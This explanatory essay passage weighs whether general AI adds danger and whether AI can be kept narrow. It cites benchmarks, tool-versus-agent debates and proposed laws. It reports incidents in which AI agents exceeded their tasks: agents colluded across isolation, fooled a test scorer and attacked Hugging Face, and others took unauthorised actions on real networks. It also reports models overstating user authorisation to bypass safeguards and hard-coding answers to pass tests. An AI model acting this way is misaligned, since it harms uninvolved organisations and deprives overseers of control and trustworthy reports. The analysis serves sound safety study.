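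The transfer experiments also count against the strictest version of Reed's claim, because training on ordinary text replaced a lot of practice at Python, but not all of it. The amount it can replace varies by task. The size of Reed's obstacle therefore depends on how much practice each new field requires. If a few hundred examples are enough, a company could collect them in weeks, and the obstacle would be small. If a field requires millions of examples, or years of waiting for results, Reed could be right that deployment sets the pace.

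### Forecasts for tasks without checkable answers

Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by having a computer check its answers and rewarding the correct ones. This is much harder for designing a building, choosing a research question or negotiating a contract. The different views therefore lead to different forecasts for these tasks.

If a few shared abilities limit performance on almost every task, performance on these tasks should rise with the general score, even where developers have done little special training. Many fields should also reach the human standard within a few years of each other. Reed should instead expect AI to improve at mathematics and code ahead of most other fields, and to improve in each of those only after companies have used it there and collected the results.

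Hanson should expect many small gains spread over many developers, with no one far ahead for long. Ngo should expect the economic effects to grow gradually for as long as people can fill the gaps. Yudkowsky's view implies some sudden gains that nobody foresaw, but is hard to test because it doesn't specify when they will come or in which tasks.

Some evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the gains may not come entirely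 from the models themselves.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise find progress both on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, and on tasks that are hard to score. Time horizons on METR's tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

So progress extends beyond tasks with checkable answers, as the few-factors argument predicts. But the best agent still fails at more than four-fifths of the freelance projects, while other agents solve famous problems in mathematics. Models with equal scores on Epoch's index also differed in how well they did its office work. This unevenness is closer to what Reed would expect.

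The improvement on freelance work could also come from training on similar projects. A better test would have people judge several generations of models on a kind of work that developers had left out of training. Outsiders would struggle to run this test, because they would need to know what was in each model's training data.

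## Whether generality adds danger, and whether AI can be kept narrow

Training that improves many abilities at once can improve some that nobody wanted to improve. In 2026, Anthropic kept hacking tasks out of one model's training, and the model became much better at hacking anyway. Breadth may also give a system more ways to reach its goals, including ways that harm people.

### Harmful routes to a harmless goal

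A chess engine can only try to win by making legal moves. An imagined Go-playing AI that phones its opponent in the middle of the night has an equally harmless goal, but its knowledge of the world lets it pursue that goal in harmful ways.

The general argument that generality adds danger is that a system that understands more fields can find more plans for achieving its goal, and some of these will harm people. Developers can forbid the harmful plans they foresee, but they won't foresee all of them. If their rules block 99% of harmful plans, a system that can find 100 such plans has about one left, while a system that can find 10,000 has about 100.

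The system doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extra resources, continued operation and freedom of action could all help a system complete its task, even if none of them is its final goal. They add that whether a system pursues these things depends on its design and the limits people place on it.

Narrow systems also find unintended ways to meet their objectives. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to drive in circles and hit the same few targets repeatedly, without finishing the race. This did no harm, because the program couldn't affect anything outside the game.

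However, a system that can find a harmful plan won't necessarily choose it. A harmless plan is often easier, and a system that knows a lot about people can also understand why they would object to a harmful one. Breadth could therefore make a system safer if training also makes it act on that understanding.

### Agents that left a security test

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, and the instructions allowed each agent to use only one particular flaw. But an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way, so many agents could not pass legitimately.

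Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They worked together on ways to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

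This closely fits the argument about harmful routes. The agents' task was limited to a test, but they attacked a company that had no part in setting it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

It is less clear how much breadth contributed. The attack itself was hacking, the skill being tested, so an agent that knew little else might have managed it. But the plan also drew on reading, organisation and persuasion. Agents read a research paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Recruiters persuaded some agents to gather information for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks.

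Agency was at least as important. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that Wijk and colleagues call "highly-persistent", and some could keep working for days. A chatbot with the same knowledge that answered one question at a time would have had little opportunity to organise an attack. One researcher noted that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in some cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from each other. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, so it can't separate these explanations.

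The number of agents mattered too. Suppose that only 1 agent in 10,000 would start something like this by itself. If a company runs 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

In this case, a single agent set up the main message board, and hundreds of others later found it.

### Other incidents in 2026

Smaller groups of agents have also gone beyond their tasks. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

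Four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) are weaker evidence. Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Mistaking a real company for part of an exercise is different from knowingly choosing a harmful plan. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, though in most of them the model probably had no chance to do anything similar.

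Such behaviour also seems to be rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safeguards, for example by overstating what a user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored. In these cases the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. This fits the argument, although at a very low rate. The company nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

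### Where the hacking ability came from

Developers' own accounts suggest that not teaching general models to hack isn't enough to make them safer, because the models can learn to hack anyway.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was much better at hacking than the company's earlier models. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The researchers say Anthropic didn't explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

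*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an outside commentary, suggests that the improvement came mainly from reinforcement learning aimed at hacking, not from a research breakthrough or larger-scale pre-training. This is only a suspicion, and it contradicts the developers' account. The two explanations could overlap, because a model that practises finding and fixing bugs in ordinary programs learns much of what it needs to find security flaws.

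Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, provides a better test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the company intentionally avoided training this model on cyber tasks, but that it improved substantially at them as it became more capable in general. Quartz (2026) gives the results of one of Anthropic's tests:

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at finding flaws | 79.4% | 80% |
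| Working attacks | 4 | 13 |

General improvement was therefore enough for Opus 5 to almost match Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but not at exploiting them. If Mythos 5 had targeted training, that could explain the remaining gap. But Mythos 5 is also slightly stronger overall, and a small general advantage can make a large difference on a task with many steps.

The gap between the two series closed within two months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the new model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. General improvement was enough to close the gap if Anthropic had again left cyber tasks out of training, but if it had included them, the result is little evidence about transfer.

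OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) compares it with two earlier models:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security challenges | 67.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |

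The security score rose by about 10 percentage points, and the score for command-line work by about 13. The improvement in security could therefore have come largely from the model getting better at operating computers. But the software engineering score hardly changed, so the model didn't improve equally at everything.

These results resemble those of the transfer experiments, in which training on ordinary text replaced some practice at Python but not all of it. Hacking has so much in common with programming that an AI trained to be an excellent general programmer would probably have some ability to hack, even if developers left hacking out of its training.

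Developers could instead try to remove a dangerous ability from a general model. According to *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing that model's cyber abilities during training. Opus 4.7 was worse at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show how well the attempt worked.

Developers also use filters, which, like instructions telling a chatbot to discuss only parcels, restrict how a model is used without narrowing what it can do. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has stricter filters for subjects such as biology and hacking. Anthropic acknowledges that these filters also block some harmless requests.

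### Whether bounded services are easier to control

Drexler thinks AI services are safer than a general agent partly because they are easier to test. Engineers can test a service that designs brackets by having it design thousands of them and measuring how many break. To test a general agent, they have to imagine what it might do in situations nobody has described.

Drexler also wants AI services to check each other's work, but they might cooperate to deceive people. He believes developers can prevent this by using systems that differ from each other, giving them different information and competing roles, and limiting what they remember and how they communicate.

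The agents in the July incident met few of these conditions. Most were copies of one model, they had similar tasks, and they found a channel that let them cooperate for days. The incident is therefore weak evidence that varied, short-lived services would do the same. But it shows that a company can wrongly believe it has isolated its agents. Using different models also didn't prevent cooperation, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

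The investigation itself relied on AI to check AI. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case in which it lied to them, but couldn't rule this out.

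A checker can be narrow if the work has a measurable result, such as whether a bracket breaks. Judging whether an unfamiliar plan is harmful requires much broader knowledge. A checker that could judge any plan for harm would be a general system, like the overseer in Ngo's objection, though developers could limit it to giving opinions.

Testing each service separately can also miss harm that comes from combining them. Suppose one service finds the people most likely to click on an advertisement, another writes the text and a third chooses when to send it. Each might pass its own tests, but together they could send gambling advertisements to addicts late at night. Somebody still has to examine the whole system, as the engineer does in Drexler's example of the spacecraft.

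### Narrow tools in the wrong hands

Even a narrow system that works as intended can be dangerous if someone uses it to do harm. In 2022, a team at a small American drug company reported an experiment in which it changed its drug-design software to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted to be even more toxic. The team didn't make any of them.

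The software had neither broad knowledge nor goals beyond its task, so making it narrower would hardly have helped. Biological design models raise a similar problem, because knowing how to make a protein work better can help in making both medicines and weapons. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people can cause severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, and that limited systems can be hard to control when people use them on a large scale or connect them to important decisions.

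But narrow and general systems may help different people. A list of molecules is little use to someone who can't make them, so design software mainly extends what an expert can do. A general model can explain unfamiliar steps and answer questions, which makes it more useful to a beginner. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

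A general agent that could also operate specialised design software might combine these dangers. It could supply some of the expertise that people normally need to use the software. The risk from a narrow tool would then depend partly on which general systems were available to use it.

Narrow tools can also be harder to monitor. A company that runs a large general model on its own computers can filter requests and ban users, but if a researcher publishes a small design model, anyone can download it and run it privately, and the researcher can't take it back. A policy that replaced a few general models with thousands of narrow ones could therefore reduce the risk of AI acting on its own but make some kinds of misuse harder to detect.

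### Proposals to build only tools

Some people hope to get most of the benefits of AI by building tools instead of agents. In an early version of this proposal, Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the plan. Karnofsky thought that even a very general AI could work as a tool, and that such a tool would be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent.

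Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the campaigning group the Future of Life Institute, also wants developers to build controllable AI tools for particular purposes, such as curing diseases or making cars safer. He opposes a race to build general systems that exceed human abilities before anyone knows how to control them.

Anthony Aguirre, another physicist and co-founder of the institute, set out a more detailed version in a 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at a high level. He would limit the computing power that developers can use to train and run AI, and make them strictly liable for harm caused by systems that combine all three properties. Systems with only one or two would face lighter rules. Some rough ratings show how this would divide existing AI:

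| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | Moderate |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| Agent that completes day-long software tasks | High | High | High |

Only the last system combines all three, as did the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The incident therefore supports Aguirre's choice of what to restrict most. His approach also keeps more of the benefits of AI than a ban on general systems would, because a broad chatbot remains legal if it has little autonomy.

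The three properties are all matters of degree, though. Because autonomy is easy to add, a regulator would have to watch what people do with a chatbot after its release as well as how its developer trained it. Aguirre's proposal also does less to address misuse of specialised systems, such as the drug-design software, because these don't combine the three properties.

### Whether competition turns tools into agents

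The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that an agreement to build only tools would be unstable, because agents are more useful and more intelligent.

Gwern argues on economic grounds that people slow down an otherwise automatic process, as in the ten-step project described earlier. A trading firm without human supervisors could therefore outperform one with them, until something went wrong. He also cites chess contests in which people and programs played as teams. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

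The argument about intelligence is that an agent can limit itself to answering questions, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. McDermott and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning to show that a general model can't beat the best possible specialist.

Gwern expects agents to be better in practice because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find which of 1,000 sections of pipe has a fault, and it can test any joint to learn which side of it the fault is on. If the system chooses each test using the earlier results, it can halve the possibilities every time, so it needs at most 10 tests. If it has to list all its tests in advance, it needs to include all 999 joints to be sure of finding the faulty section.

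This is a good reason to let AI choose its own data, but not necessarily to let it act freely in the world. Engineers could let a system choose tests on one pipeline and nothing else. Drexler's services could do the same within fixed budgets. Gwern would answer that a system can do more as it gains control over more of its surroundings, so there will always be pressure to loosen the limits.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that developers may not be able to choose. It argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, because hard problems require initiative. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers. Neither users nor Anthropic wanted this, but training had rewarded cheating that went undetected.

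The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that people will build useful agents, but disputes that agency is the main source of their intelligence. By his account, developers used 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to train it to predict text from fixed data, and only a little more to turn it into a chatbot. He compares the pre-trained model to a forklift that does the heavy lifting, and concludes that tools and agents will specialise in different work rather than one replacing the other.

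Barak's figure predates a large increase in developers' use of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 was trained with much more of it than o1 and was far better at programming, which supports Gwern's view. But a model can practise mathematics through reinforcement learning and only answer questions after its release, so a very capable tool still seems possible.

Keeping it a tool is harder, as Barak's own argument helps to show. If pre-training a model took 10²⁵ operations and making it an agent takes another 0.1%, the extra step takes only 10²² operations. Many organisations that could not afford to train the model could afford this step. A policy that allowed powerful general tools would therefore have to stop people from copying the models or converting them into agents.

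The market has so far moved as Gwern expected. By February 2026, OpenAI was describing its coding model as a step towards a single general agent for technical work, and companies now use agents for long software tasks. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of disasters can slow this trend. His argument shows that tools would need protection from competition, but not that governments can't provide it.

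### How laws draw the line

The European Union's AI Act tries to separate general models from narrow ones. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't specify how wide, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rough test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

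Training a language model takes about six operations per connection for each token. A model with 1 billion connections would therefore pass the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³

Computing power is easier to measure than generality, but the two are only loosely related. Someone could use 10²⁴ operations to train a chess program that can do nothing else, and the guidelines would still treat it as narrow. Developers also keep finding ways to train small models more efficiently, so a fairly general model could fall below the threshold. The guidelines allow for exceptions, so regulators still have to judge the range of tasks a model can do.

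Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill, in September 2026. It has not become law. Their summary of the bill gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

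The first definition, which is about breadth, has the same problem as the European one because the summary doesn't define "a broad range". Current models exceed most people at mathematics and programming but fail at most freelance projects, so lawyers could argue about whether they already qualify. Including systems that are easy to modify closes a loophole, since a developer could otherwise avoid the definition by releasing a model with some abilities missing and letting customers add them.

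The second definition doesn't mention breadth. The bill also targets "precursor" traits, meaning particular dangerous abilities that a system might have before it became superintelligent. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* gives the example of subverting shutdown commands, and the sponsors' summary also mentions unauthorised cyberattacks. These traits would be easier to test for than generality. A narrow system, such as a program that only attacked computers, could also have such traits.

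But a model that can break into a computer can also help the computer's owner secure it, so a regulator might have to distinguish between being able to attack and being likely to do so without permission. The July agents attacked without permission, but OpenAI discovered this only after running them in large numbers.

The two laws also attach different consequences to the definition. In Europe, a developer whose model counts as general-purpose has duties such as documenting it. Under the American bill, people who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A vague definition is therefore a much more serious problem in the American bill, because it would help determine who has committed a crime.

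### What a narrow-only policy would give up

Under a policy that allowed only narrow systems, people would lose little in fields where those systems already lead. They would still have WeatherNext for forecasts, AlphaFold for protein structures and Stockfish for chess. They might also get some of the medical advances they most want from AI, since even MIRI thinks a fairly limited medical system might find cures for cancer.

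The losses would be largest in work that crosses fields or is too varied for anyone to build a separate system for each task. One general model can translate a letter, explain a contract and repair a spreadsheet. Narrow systems could still do some programming and mathematics, but an agent that develops software for a hospital has to know something about hospitals as well as code. Without general models, people would have to supply that knowledge and connect the systems themselves.

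A strict policy that banned broad pre-training as well as general products would also make many specialised products worse. In the tests on retinal images, networks did much better if they had first trained on everyday photographs, and small language models often learn from the answers of large ones. Developers would lose both methods.

It is hard to judge how a ban on general models would affect computer security. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. They expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long term, though perhaps not at first. If everyone obeyed a ban, attackers and defenders would both lose these abilities, but if only law-abiding companies obeyed it, defenders would lose more than attackers.

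Aguirre's approach would give up less, because it would allow general systems that advise people and narrow systems that act for them. The main loss would be speed, because people would still have to do some steps. Many users would accept the delay, but it would matter much more in fields where AI can already do almost all the work, or where a rival country or company has removed its human supervisors.

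Governments could also allow a few closely monitored organisations to train general models and use them only to produce narrow tools for everyone else. This would preserve the benefits of broad training for medical imaging and small language models. But the general models would still run inside those organisations, as OpenAI's research model did in July 2026, so the public would still depend on the organisations' ability to contain them.
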